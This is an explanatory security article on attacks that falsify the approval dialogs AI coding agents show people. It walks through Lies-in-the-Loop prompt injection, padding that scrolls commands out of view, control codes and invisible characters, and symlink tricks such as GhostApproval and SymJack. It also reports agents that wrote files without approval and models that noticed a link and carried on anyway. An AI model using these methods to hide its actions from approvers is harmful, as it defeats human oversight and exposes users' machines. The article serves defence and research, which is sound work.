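# Attacks that falsify what AI agents ask people to approve

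## How AI agents ask for approval, and where the text comes from

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or call online services. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so many agents stop before a risky one and ask a person to approve it. The request appears as an approval dialog, which is a box or a few lines of text about the action, with choices such as allow or refuse. Security writers often call this human-in-the-loop (HITL) control.

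An attacker who can influence the text in the dialog may be able to get a person to approve one action while the machine carries out another. In August 2025, the software security company Checkmarx reported such an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* calls the attack Lies-in-the-Loop. In the demonstration, the dialog looked like an offer to repair a security flaw, but approving it ran a program the researchers had chosen, which was only a calculator.

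### Agents, harnesses and planted instructions

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with ordinary software, called the harness, and give the model a list of tools with a description of each. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is short structured text that names the tool and supplies its arguments. For a file edit, the arguments might be a file name, the words to remove and the words to replace them with. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The model and harness repeat this process until the task is done. The model chooses the actions, but the harness performs them and also draws the approval dialog.

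In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content that an agent will read, and the model follows them. This works because an agent has to read an email to summarise it, and models can't reliably distinguish text they should report from instructions they should follow. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical carriers. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the prompt.

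Coding agents take in text from many more places. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes security guidance, lists issue reports, proposed code changes and the comments on them, README files, error messages, release notes and web pages. It also lists responses from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Strangers can write to several of these. For example, a stranger can hide instructions in an issue report on a public software project, and the instructions will reach the model when a developer asks the agent to fix that issue.

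Developers train models to resist planted instructions, but Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, judges that such training reduces a model's susceptibility without eliminating it. Google describes its work on the problem as a continuous effort to catalogue new attacks and revise its defences. If some injections will always get through, it makes sense to add a check at the point where the agent acts.

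### One approval from start to finish

Suppose a developer, Ana, asks a coding agent to correct a misspelled word in her project's notes, which are in a file called notes.txt. The agent reads the file, and the model writes a tool call that would replace the word, but nothing on the disk has changed yet.

The harness now has to determine whether this action needs approval, and products do this differently. Google's framework for its assistant Gemini requires confirmation only for certain actions, such as deleting a calendar event. Some coding agents use a classifier, a second model that sorts proposed actions by risk so that people see fewer dialogs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* says that developers can also place the check in the tool itself, or in the system the tool connects to, instead of the harness. In its example, an application that writes social media posts would ask for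 approval within the tool that publishes them.

If the action needs approval, the harness shows a dialog and waits. Ana reads it and allows or refuses the edit. If she allows it, the harness makes the edit and passes the result to the model.

Ana doesn't normally inspect the tool call itself; she answers based on what the harness shows her. Some time also passes after the harness shows the dialog and before the action runs. Unless the harness ties her answer to one exact action, which security engineers call binding, a different action could run under the same approval. Weng lists this kind of swap among the ways an approval can fail, along with false summaries and commands too long or too obscure to read.

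### Who writes the dialog

Ana's dialog might contain three kinds of text, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The model writes a one-sentence summary of the action, such as "Fix a spelling mistake in the project notes", but nothing forces the summary to match the action. Claude Code's dialog includes a one-line description of this sort, and Checkmarx found that an attacker could change it through indirect prompt injection. Checkmarx also says it doesn't know how Claude Code, or any other agent, produces the description.

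A dialog may also show the literal command or the arguments of the tool call. This is better evidence because the harness will act on this text. But the model wrote it too, and an injected instruction can affect which command the model proposes, how long it is, and what harmless-looking material surrounds the part that matters. A person can therefore see the exact command and still miss what it does.

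Finally, the harness computes some facts from the action, such as the folder in which a command will run, the real location of a file, or a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after an edit. Ordinary code produces these facts, and an injected instruction can't simply change that code's output. The facts can still be incomplete. For example, a harness might correctly show the folder but leave out the destination of a network request, which Ana needed to know.

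Weng says that the agent describes its own action in the approval dialog, so people approve a summary instead of the action itself. Checkmarx's examples don't support a claim that broad, because the Claude Code dialogs in them show the command as well as the description. This is still a problem, because the model supplies both the description and the command, and many dialogs show little else.

Users can't always tell whether ordinary code or the model wrote the text they are asked to approve. In an example from Google's post, a user asks Gemini to delete all of one Saturday's events, and Gemini lists three events with their details and asks for confirmation. The list is strong evidence of what will be deleted if ordinary code took it from the calendar entries due for deletion, but if the model wrote it, it is a summary, and the deletion could in principle cover something else. The post doesn't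 specify where the list came from, and the two versions could look identical to a user.

### Four accounts of the same edit

Even Ana's spelling correction has more than one accurate description. Suppose she shares one set of notes between several projects, so notes.txt in this project is a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to a file elsewhere.

| Account | Where it comes from | Ana's edit |
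|---|---|---|
| Summary | The model | "Fix a spelling mistake in the project notes" |
| File name given | The model, as an argument of the tool call | notes.txt |
| Resolved path | The operating system, after following the link | /home/ana/shared/notes.txt |
| Practical effect | Whatever uses the file afterwards | The corrected word appears in every project that shares the notes |

Nobody has attacked Ana, and all four accounts are true. But a dialog with only the first two would lead her to expect a change in one project, when the edit affects several. She would presumably have agreed anyway. An attack on approval succeeds when somebody deliberately arranges for the person to see one account while the machine acts on another, and the difference would have changed the person's answer.

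The fix depends on where the mismatch occurs. If the summary misdescribes the command, the harness can show the command itself or write its own description from it. If the file name is a link that hides the real destination, the harness can follow the link before asking for approval and show the resolved path.

The gap between knowing which file will change and knowing what the change will do is harder to close. Ana may see the exact path and have no idea what depends on the file. Weng describes a related difficulty, the semantic gap. Software observes low-level events at the moment of action, such as a file write or the start of a program, and somebody has to translate them into terms a person can judge. Weng's proposed standard for honest dialogs, Consent Integrity, covers whether the dialog truthfully shows the action that will run, but not whether the person understands it.

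### What the attacker controls

In the basic case, the attacker can only put text where an agent will read it. They have no account on Ana's machine and can't change the harness or press the allow button, so they need her to press it.

If the injection works, the attacker gains influence over everything the model writes, including the summary, the command and its arguments. This influence is unreliable, because the model may ignore the planted text, or follow part of it and garble the rest. An attacker who runs a malicious MCP server starts from a stronger position, because they supply the descriptions of its tools directly. OWASP warns that they can also change a tool's definition after the user has approved it.

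Weng assumes a much stronger attacker than in the basic case. This attacker completely controls the agent, including its reasoning, tool calls, summaries and every character it writes into the terminal or code editor. They also know the full design of the defence. A planted web page usually can't achieve this much, but the assumption is sensible for designing a defence because it also covers poisoned tools and models with hidden backdoors. In Weng's model, the attacker can't control the separate program that examines the action and describes it to the person, the mechanism that stops the agent from acting without going through that program, or the channel on which the person reads the description and answers.

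Existing products rarely separate these so cleanly. In the attacks described here, the operating system, the harness and the person are trusted, meaning that the attacker hasn't taken over any of them. The screen can still show false information, because a harness designed to copy the model's summary into the dialog will copy a false summary too.

### Why approval became a standard safeguard

The argument for asking a person to approve an agent's action is that no earlier defence can guarantee the model won't be fooled, so someone who hasn't been fooled should look at the action before it happens.

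OWASP recommends human approval as a defence against two of the risks in its Top 10 for applications built on language models. One is prompt injection. SC Media, a security news outlet, summarises OWASP's advice as putting checkpoints in front of privileged operations and requiring the user's explicit confirmation before anything irreversible. The other is excessive agency, which means that a system can do damage when its model produces unexpected or manipulated output. OWASP attributes this to tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and too much autonomy, the last of which approval addresses.

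OWASP illustrates these remedies with a personal assistant that has access to a user's mailbox to summarise incoming messages. The tool its developer chose can also send mail, so a malicious email can trick the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The developer could have chosen a tool that only reads mail, or given the assistant read-only access to the account. Failing that, the assistant could draft messages for the user to review and send.

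The last option is a fairly strong form of approval if the mail program shows the actual draft and recipient, because the user then judges the message itself. Many approval dialogs show much less. OWASP also treats approval as one measure among several. It tells developers to enforce authorisation in the systems that receive an agent's requests, rather than letting a model decide what is allowed.

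That advice comes from the 2025 edition, where excessive agency was sixth. In the 2026 edition it is third, and prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. When OWASP (2026) announced the new list, it quoted Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, who said that excessive agency was where expert judgment and the incident data agreed most clearly. He concluded that the priority was containment, which means limiting, before an agent acts, what it can reach if it is fooled. Unlike approval, containment doesn't depend on anybody reading a dialog correctly.

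Google's guidance is similar to OWASP's. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a Google paper on agent security that calls for explicit human confirmation of critical or irreversible actions, such as large deletions, significant payments and changes to security settings. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* advises people who build Android apps to require human approval for all high-impact operations.

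It is less clear how much Google relies on the dialog. Checkmarx quotes Google describing human approval in Gemini as "a final safeguard" against the results of a successful injection. In its June 2025 post on Gemini's defences, Google doesn't use that phrase and lists user confirmation as one of five measures added to a model already trained on adversarial examples. The others are classifiers that filter out malicious content, reminders to the model to stick to the user's task, the removal of suspicious links and external images, and notices that tell users when Gemini has blocked something.

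The difference in wording matters because the approval dialog is the final safeguard. By the time it appears, the injection has already got past the model and any filters in front of it. The person is therefore relying on text from a model that may be following the attacker's instructions, while the design depends on that text being accurate. Checkmarx's central objection is that people can only respond to what the agent presents to them. OWASP covers a related concern in a separate list of risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes an entry called Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, in which attackers manipulate people by exploiting their excessive trust in agents.

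Approval is still useful against the model's own mistakes, which cause many harmful actions. No attacker is disguising these actions, so a person who sees a plain description of a bad command can refuse it. The argument against approval is strongest when approval is the only safeguard against a serious action by a misled model, and the model supplies most of what the person reads.

### Falsified, skipped and disabled approval

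In a falsified approval, a person answers a dialog, but the action that runs differs from what the dialog led them to expect. Approval can also fail when the harness runs a risky action without asking, or when somebody has turned off approval requests. The security firm Trail of Bits reported an example of these other failures in October 2025, and Zenity's AgentForger, from July 2026, is another.

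OWASP notes that many developers run coding agents in auto-accept mode, in which the agent acts with the developer's full permissions and little oversight. An attacker who injects an instruction then has no need to forge an approval dialog. Better-worded approval requests won't help these developers, so they need limits on what the agent can reach, such as a restricted environment and short-lived credentials.

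Falsified approval is also harder to spot afterwards than a skipped question. When a harness skips a question, its log may show a risky action with no approval next to it, which an investigator can follow up. After a falsified dialog, the log shows a question and a yes. OWASP advises organisations to record which developer approved which AI-generated change, but that record would list Ana as approving something she never saw.

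## False descriptions and commands pushed out of view

Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* (September 2025) is the fullest public account of a falsified approval dialog. It follows an attack on Claude Code from a planted issue report to a developer's approval. Checkmarx's second report, from December 2025, described more ways to falsify the dialog and proposed fixes.

### From an issue report to a yes

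In their first attack, which didn't deceive the user, the researchers had Claude Code run a routine status check on every file in a folder, including one whose name contained a second command. Claude Code copied the name into its own command, and the machine ran the second command, which opened a calculator. Anthropic replied that a dialog had shown the command first, so the user could have refused it. The researchers then set out to show that the dialog was easy to defeat.

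The researchers used a saved prompt that Anthropic recommended in its guide to Claude Code. The prompt tells the agent to read an issue report on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and work out a fix. The researchers then posted an issue report disguised as a notice about security rules. It told the agent to run a certain command whenever it checked the status of files, and to attach a long passage of text to that command.

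They then asked Claude Code to deal with the issue. The agent fetched the report, and the model followed the planted rules as though they were part of the job. It wrote a tool call that contained both the researchers' command and the long passage. Because this call would run a command on the machine, the harness paused and showed an approval dialog. The command in the dialog had scrolled off the top of the terminal, leaving only harmless text with a question under it. Pressing Enter approved the call.

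In a more persuasive version, the attached text imitated the results of a security review. It described a serious flaw in the developer's code and proposed a fix, so approving the command looked like accepting the fix.

Checkmarx says this worked on every developer it tested, all of whom had consented. It doesn't say how many there were, how it chose them, what they knew beforehand, or whether any of them also saw an accurate dialog for comparison. The researchers also say that they couldn't reproduce everything consistently and that models behave differently from run to run. The attack succeeds only if the model follows the planted text and the person approves the result. Checkmarx gives no rate for either, so its demonstrations are good evidence that the attack is possible but poor evidence of how often it would succeed.

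Even an approval dialog that shows the full command may not reveal an attack. In another test, the researchers published a package (a bundle of reusable code) whose installation script was meant to give an outsider control of the machine. They asked Claude Code to install it and again attached a reassuring message. The takeover failed because the test machine lacked a program the script needed, and a calculator opened instead. A developer who scrolled up would presumably have seen an ordinary install command, because the harmful code was in the package's script.

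### Long text after the command

A terminal prints from top to bottom and keeps the newest lines in view. In Claude Code's dialog, the command comes first and the question comes last, so a long enough passage between them pushes the command out of the window. The passage can be part of the command because a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, ignores comments. When the researchers made the terminal window taller, the command reappeared. With the longer fake review, they found the command hard to spot even when they scrolled up to look for it.

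Checkmarx recommends clearer borders around the parts of a dialog. In its tests, only a one-pixel line separated Claude Code's dialog from the rest of the terminal. Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for the VS Code editor, marked off the command much more visibly.

The fake security review is convincing because it reads like Claude Code's own message to the developer. A strong border around the command would show that the review is part of the text about to run, where a review wouldn't normally appear. But the developer would have to notice this, and the border wouldn't bring the hidden line back onto the screen. Checkmarx says the Copilot layout isn't foolproof, and it doesn't report how the approval rates compared between the programs.

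Limiting the dialog's length deals with the padding more directly. Checkmarx considers this a minor but reasonable measure, since very long dialogs rarely help anybody. Two flaws in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, show that a lot depends on what the harness does when a request exceeds the limit.

The first flaw was in OpenClaw's Mac application, which lets a web link send a message to the agent after the user confirms it. According to *CVE-2026-26320* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the confirmation dialog showed only the first 240 characters of the message, but the agent received all of it when the user clicked "Run". An attacker could fill the visible part with harmless text and blank space and put the real request after it. The attacker didn't need to mislead a model, because the harness itself cut the text short. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.6 to 2026.2.13,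 and the developers fixed it in 2026.2.14.

A similar flaw affected OpenClaw's approval of commands until version 2026.5.18. NVD's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) describes how a very long command could begin harmlessly and end with something the approver never saw. The attacker had to be an authenticated user of the system, which requires more access than a stranger needs to post an issue report. Miggo's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9*, told people who hadn't upgraded to avoid approving unusually long commands.

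A length limit therefore has to apply to the action as well as the display. If a command is too long to show, the harness can refuse to run it or make the person page through all of it before answering. If the harness shows only the first part but runs the whole command, the limit hides the rest from the person, just as the attacker's padding would.

### Harmless text on both sides

Checkmarx's December report points out that an attacker can put harmless text before the command as well as after it. A developer who knows about padding and scrolls to the top of the dialog would then find more harmless text and might well stop looking. Pinning the first line of the command beside the question would fail for the same reason. Checkmarx doesn't report separately how developers responded to this version.

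Separating a command from its arguments is a more promising repair. A shell normally receives one string of text and scans it for special characters that end one command and begin another, so an attacker can hide a second command in the middle of a long passage or in a file name. Operating systems also let a program start another one without a shell. The harness supplies the program's name and a list of arguments, and the system passes each argument along as plain data. In Checkmarx's first test, the system would have treated the file name only as a file name.

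Checkmarx expects this to help with dialogs too, and suggests splitting long commands into several smaller dialogs. The harness could show the program on one line and each argument on its own line, and a second program would need a separate request.

This approach has some difficulties. Developers constantly chain commands in the shell, and a coding agent that couldn't would be less useful. Some programs run whatever code they receive as an argument, so a neat list might consist of a familiar program name and one incomprehensible argument. Splitting a harmful sequence into steps can also make each step look innocent.

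The list also has to match what will run. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) describes a version of OpenClaw that removed blank space around the parts of a command before displaying them, but ran the original text. A program name with a space at the end looked the same as one without, so a person could approve one program and the machine could run another. *GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that on Windows, OpenClaw's approval text could leave out arguments at the end of a command even though the command still ran with them.

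### A false one-line description

An attacker can falsify the one-line description in Claude Code's dialog to mislead the reader about a command that is short and fully visible. This would work best with commands the reader can't easily interpret. If padding also pushes the command out of view, the false description gives a hurried developer a reason not to scroll to it. Checkmarx shows a false description in a Claude Code dialog but doesn't measure how much such descriptions influence people's answers.

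Checkmarx proposes deriving the description from the rest of the dialog once that is complete, so that the description can reflect the actual risk. A separate model could do this without reading the issue report, which would remove one way for the attacker to influence the description. But the model would still have to read the command, and the attacker may have written most of it.

Ordinary code can produce a misleading summary too. According to OSV's *GHSA-rw39-5899-8mxp*, when one command was wrapped in another, some versions of OpenClaw displayed only the inner one. The display could therefore show a harmless request for a version number and leave out the outer program, which an attacker had placed on the machine. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.11.

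It seems better for a harness to show the complete command with a description that code has derived from the action than to drop the description altogether. Most dialogs aren't under attack, and in those an accurate description helps people who can't read shell commands.

### Markdown that could imitate the dialog

Markdown is a simple notation that uses certain characters to produce headings, links or boxes of code. Many chat programs display it as formatted text. If a program does this with an attacker's text, the attacker may be able to create elements that look like parts of the program.

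Checkmarx tested this in Copilot Chat with a direct injection, in which the researchers typed the instructions into the prompt themselves. The dialog first displayed everything correctly inside a code box, so the user could see what was about to run. The injected Markdown turned into formatting only after the user had approved or skipped the command. Checkmarx acknowledges that this delayed formatting created no additional risk to the approval.

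The more serious version is hypothetical. If an agent formatted the injected text before the user answered, an attacker could close the box containing the real command, push it out of view with a long explanation, and open a second box containing a harmless command. The user would then see a forged dialog inside the real one. Checkmarx guesses that an agent with this weakness already exists or will exist, but doesn't identify one. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* is less careful, saying that injected content can in some cases replace dangerous commands with innocuous ones on the screen.

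The repair is to escape the text, converting characters with a special meaning into ordinary visible ones. Web developers have long done the same to stop visitors from inserting code into pages. Escaping is probably the most dependable of the repairs that Checkmarx proposes, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the text is malicious. The harness has to escape the text every time it displays it, even after the user has answered, since they may scroll back to check what they approved. Escaping wouldn't have stopped the fake security review in Claude Code, because that was plain text.

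### Blank space, control codes and invisible characters

Some attacks manipulate individual characters. In June 2025, two days after Google released Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the terminal, the security company Tracebit reported an attack that used blank space to hide part of a command from the user. This happened in the display of commands that had already been allowed, not in an approval dialog.

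The attack began with instructions planted in a project's documentation, which led Gemini to request a harmless text search. The dialog described the search accurately, and the user could allow it once or for the rest of the session. If they chose the second option, Gemini CLI compared later commands with the allowed one, but the comparison was crude. A command that began with the search and continued with something else could still count as allowed and run without another dialog.

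Gemini CLI still printed each command it ran, so the user might have noticed the theft afterwards. Tracebit found that if a command contained a long run of blank characters and produced some output, the part after the blanks ran without appearing on the screen. In the demonstration, the hidden part sent the user's environment variables, which can include passwords and access keys, to another machine. The logs Tracebit found on the user's machine seemed to contain only the user's prompts, so they would have been little help to an investigator.

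Google fixed the problem in version 0.1.14, released on 25 July 2025. When Tracebit tried the same injection again, the whole command was visible, and Gemini CLI asked for approval of the additional programs in it. The approval request matters more, because displaying a malicious command doesn't stop it from running. Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude tool. Neither appeared vulnerable, which Tracebit attributed partly to more careful parsing of commands.

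Terminal control codes give an attacker more options than blank space does. These are character sequences that a terminal acts on instead of printing, for example to change a colour or move the cursor. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reported that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code didn't filter them from the descriptions and outputs of MCP tools. A malicious server could print white text on a white background, write over earlier lines, clear the screen, or show a link whose text named a different site from the one it opened. The model would still read the hidden text, but the person would see nothing suspicious.

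Those tests concerned tool descriptions and output, but the same codes have reached approval dialogs in OpenClaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026), a tool's title could carry control codes into both the approval prompt and the permission log, falsifying what a terminal displayed. This could deceive both the person approving the action and anyone who later read the log in a terminal. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in March 2026 by removing the codes from tool titles. Trail of Bits had suggested a simpler method, replacing the one byte that begins every such code with a placeholder.

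Invisible characters are a related problem. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes some that take up no space on the screen. A computer still treats them as part of a name, so two file names can look identical and refer to different files. OpenClaw's *Security: escape invisible exec approval format chars*, a change to the program, makes the approval dialog show a visible code wherever such a character occurs. The command itself stays the same, but the person sees more accurately what will run.

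This is better than deleting the characters from the display, which would produce the same kind of mismatch as the trimmed space GitLab described. But the change covers only what Unicode classes as "format" characters. The byte that begins terminal control codes, ordinary blank space, and letters from other alphabets that resemble Latin ones are not in that class, and each needs to be handled separately.

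Invisible characters can also carry the injection itself. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes instructions in a GitHub issue that people can't see but that Google's coding agent Jules follows. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Sourcegraph fixed a similar weakness in its agent Amp after a report in June 2025, apparently by cleaning the text before the model received it. Cleaning the input makes it harder to mislead the model with hidden text, but it doesn't guarantee that a later dialog is accurate, so a harness also has to clean the text it shows to people.

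### Asking another model to check the dialog

Since no single fix covers all of these manipulations, Checkmarx also proposes guardrails, which are checks that run after the agent writes its request and before the person sees it. A guardrail could compare commands with a list of permitted ones, look for known attack patterns, or check that the description matches the command. Ordinary code can do the first two, but the third requires some understanding of what a command does, so a language model is an obvious choice.

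The checking model has to read the text it is checking, so an attacker can target it the same way they targeted the agent through the issue report. Suppose the agent's request contains a dangerous command and a long passage from an attacker. The harness gives both to the checker and tells it to report anything suspicious. The attacker can add a sentence addressed to the checker, or make the passage sound like a legitimate reason for the command. Checkmarx warns that a guardrail built on a language model is itself open to prompt injection.

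A checker may still catch attacks that would otherwise get through, since the attacker has to mislead two models with the same text. That is harder than misleading one model if the two differ, but probably not much harder if they are copies. The harness can also remove comments and padding before the checker sees the command. This requires code that reliably identifies them, and file names and arguments can still contain instructions.

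If the harness lets the checker approve actions by itself, an attacker who fools the checker no longer needs the person's approval. If the checker can only block actions or add a warning, the attacker still needs the person to approve the action, and the person sees the same dialog they would have seen without a checker. Labelling the dialog as checked would weaken this protection, because it would give the person a reason to read less carefully.

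## File names that hide where a change will land

A dialog that is short, complete and accurate can still mislead if the file name in it belongs to a symbolic link. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes attacks of this kind on six coding agents. Two months earlier, Adversa AI's *SymJack* had described a different way to achieve the same result, also in six products. The reports overlap on some products and together cover nine companies.

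### How a link redirects a write

A symbolic link, such as Ana's notes.txt, contains only the path of another file or folder. According to *symlink(7)*, a Linux manual page, most file operations follow links automatically. A program that opens a link gets the target without having to detect the link. The target can be a folder, a file on another disk, another link, or a file that doesn't exist yet.

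Git, the program that most developers use to copy projects, preserves links, so a project downloaded from a stranger can contain them. Creating the links needs no special permission on macOS and Linux, but Windows by default requires developer mode or administrator rights. This attack takes more than filing an issue report, because the developer has to download the attacker's project and open it in an agent.

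A simple harness copies the file name from the model's tool call into the approval dialog. After the user approves, it passes the same name to the operating system, which follows any symbolic link and changes the file the link points to. Unless the harness's developers wrote code to find that file's real path, the dialog can show only the name the model gave.

Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a request for "exports/latest" in a project folder, where that entry is a link to payroll data stored outside the project. A check that only tests whether the name begins with the project's folder will accept the request.

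### Six products and the same trick

Wiz built a project in which an apparently ordinary settings file was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine, such as the list of keys that allow remote login without a password. The project's README asked for an addition to the settings file. When the researchers told an agent to set up the project, it followed the README and wrote the addition to the sensitive file. An attacker who added a key this way could then log in to the machine.

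All six agents followed the link, but they differed in what they showed the user and when.

| Product | What the user saw | When the file changed | Repair by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A dialog with the link's name | After approval | Newer versions follow the link and warn |
| Cursor | The proposed changes, under the link's name | After the user clicked "Accept" | Fixed in version 3.0 |
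| Google Antigravity | A dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button | Before the button appeared | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons | Before the buttons appeared | None announced |
| Augment | No dialog or buttons | Without any request | None announced |

Augment also followed links to read files without asking. The researchers pointed a link at a file of made-up cloud credentials outside the project and asked the agent about keys in the project. It opened the file and displayed credentials from it in the chat.

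Wiz calls all this a "category-level blind spot", which fairly describes the link-following, but only Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity had falsified approvals. Augment skipped approval, and Amazon Q and Windsurf offered the user a choice only after the write had happened. Showing the real destination would have helped users of the first three products much more than users of the others, who could not refuse before the write.

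The official record of the Cursor flaw also differs from Wiz's account. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor did try to resolve the path before writing, to confirm that the file was inside the project. If that failed, Cursor wrote to the unresolved path without approval. An attacker could cause the failure, for example by making the link point to a file that didn't exist yet. In Wiz's test, by contrast, the user saw and accepted the changes. These may be two routes through the same faulty code, but neither account explains the difference.

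It's also unclear how much Amazon changed. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes the flaw as a missing check on links that lead outside the project. It doesn't mention the "Undo" button or say whether the agent now waits for an answer before it writes.

Wiz tested software, not people, and doesn't report how often each model followed the README or how many developers would have noticed something odd. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* says there is no evidence that anybody has used the technique in a real attack. Wiz also has a commercial interest, since it sells a monitoring product that it says detects these links. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out that Google owns Wiz, so one of the tested products belongs to its parent company. The specific observations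 are still fairly solid, because Wiz published screenshots and three vendors shipped fixes.

### What the model had noticed

Many models write out their reasoning before acting, which a product may or may not show to the user. Wiz found that Claude Code's reasoning included the statement "this is a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the dialog then read only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Amazon Q's reasoning also identified the link, and the agent wrote to it anyway. Augment commented in the chat that the supposed settings file was a shell configuration file, and carried on.

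Wiz attributes the same sentence about a shell configuration file to both Claude Code and Augment, so one of the attributions may be a mistake. Wiz's finding about Claude Code doesn't depend on that sentence, because Wiz quotes the remark about the settings file separately.

Wiz sums this up by saying that the agent knew and the user didn't. The harness probably builds its question from the tool call, which contains the link's name, and not from the agent's reasoning, which is separate text.

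Adding the model's reasoning to the dialog would be a poor fix. An attacker who can influence the model can also influence its reasoning, and on another run the model might not notice the link at all. The operating system can report the real location without the model's help. The finding is also a reason not to rely on the model to refuse, since these models identified the link or its target and continued.

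Wiz classifies the misleading dialog as CWE-451, an entry in the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. *CWE-451* covers interfaces that don't properly represent critical information to the user, so that someone can obscure or fake the information or its source. The entry dates from 2006, and most of its examples come from web browsers and chat programs. One subtype, visual truncation, includes using blank space to push a warning sign out of view, much like the padding in Checkmarx's attack. In another example, a program removed terminal control codes from the file name shown in its permission dialog but kept them in the name it used, so a user might grant access to the wrong file.

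A GhostApproval dialog misrepresents the change even though every word in it is true. It gives the link's name accurately, but the user can't tell from that name where the change will land, which is the critical information.

MITRE notes that many misrepresentation problems result from another weakness. Here that weakness is following links carelessly, and it is the only one the official records for Cursor and Amazon Q mention. The careless link following and the misleading dialog need separate fixes. A harness that blocks writes outside the project deals with the most obvious danger, but if a link leads to a different file inside the project, the dialog may still show only the link's name. SymJack exploited such links in several products.

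### A copied video that changed the agent's settings

Coding agents usually look for an instruction file when they start in a project, and treat it as guidance from the developer. In Adversa AI's test project, this file included an instruction to copy some videos into a documentation folder. The supposed videos contained settings, and the destinations were links to the agent's configuration files.

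The agent asked to run an ordinary shell command that copied a video, and the dialog showed the whole command. When the user approved it, the operating system followed the link and overwrote the configuration. The new configuration listed an MCP server. When the user next restarted the agent, it started that server, which ran the researchers' code with the user's full permissions. The code in the demonstration was harmless, but an attacker's code could have stolen passwords or access keys.

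Most of the repairs proposed for Lies-in-the-Loop wouldn't have helped against SymJack. Escaping special characters, limiting the dialog's length and showing the complete command all ensure that people see the command as written. In SymJack they did see it, but it didn't contain the information they needed.

Adversa AI says the attack worked on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the related Antigravity CLI, Cursor's terminal agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Cursor asks the user before it runs an MCP server defined in a project, so the researchers changed the user's global configuration instead. Copilot warned about links that led outside the project, but it displayed the link's name or path instead of the target's. It gave no warning if the target was inside the project, as Copilot's MCP configuration was.

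The report's summary describes an attack that needs one approval, but in the detailed account of Claude Code, the user first agrees to trust the project and then approves two copies, one for each configuration file. That is still little to ask of a user who expects an agent to move files.

An agent may run on automated servers that build and test software, with nobody there to approve its actions. Adversa AI points out that the same project could then attack the server without anyone clicking anything. A more accurate dialog wouldn't help, because no one would be reading it.

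### Which check looked at what

The planted instructions changed the configuration despite several safeguards. Adversa AI explains that the safeguards checked different representations of the write, and none followed the link.

| Safeguard | What it examined | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about sensitive files | Paths given to the agent's own editing tools | This write, because a shell command made it |
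| Approval dialog for shell commands | The text of the command | The destination after following the link |
| The model | The name of the file and the request to copy it | The contents, since copying a file doesn't require reading it |
| Question about trusting the project | The folder as a whole, once per session | Each later action in that folder |
| Rules for project settings | Which settings a project may contain | That an attacker had just supplied them |

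The agents' editing tools protected sensitive files, such as configuration files. The instructions avoided this protection by asking for a shell copy, since shell commands don't go through those tools. The approval dialog was then the only check on this write, and it relied on the command's text.

If all of these agents had used one piece of code to find the destination of every write, and had passed the result to both the warnings and the dialog, the user would have seen a request to change the agent's configuration instead of a request to copy a video. Some people would probably have approved the configuration change too.

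Adversa AI argues that the flaw is in the design of coding agents as a category. All the agents it tested trust a project's instruction file, provide a shell alongside their better-protected editing tools, show the literal command, and start MCP servers from a configuration file. It concludes that any agent with these four features is exposed, including unreleased ones. This seems a reasonable prediction, but Adversa AI tested only particular versions of six products, and the attack worked differently in Cursor and Copilot because of details specific to them. Adversa AI is also a security vendor, and its report recommends runtime protection for agents. Neither firm explains how it chose its products or describes one that resisted, so we can't estimate from their results what share of coding agents have the problem.

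### Following the link before asking

Both firms recommend that the harness resolve the path before deciding anything about a write. In the method from the UT Austin slides, the harness resolves both the project's own folder and the requested path, then checks whether the requested path is inside the folder. If it isn't, the harness refuses or asks.

An agent usually has several tools that work with files, and each one needs to check where a symbolic link leads. A change to the code editor Zed, *agent: Prompt for permission for symlinks outside the project*, makes its agent ask for permission when a link leads outside the project. The change altered 19 code files and added more than 4,000 lines.

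According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation from late October 2026, a rule that allows an action applies only if both the requested path and the resolved path match it, whereas a rule that forbids an action applies if either path matches. Suppose Ana allows the agent to read everything in her project and forbids it to read her folder of login keys. If a link in the project leads to a key, only the rule that forbids reading applies, so the harness blocks the agent from reading the key.

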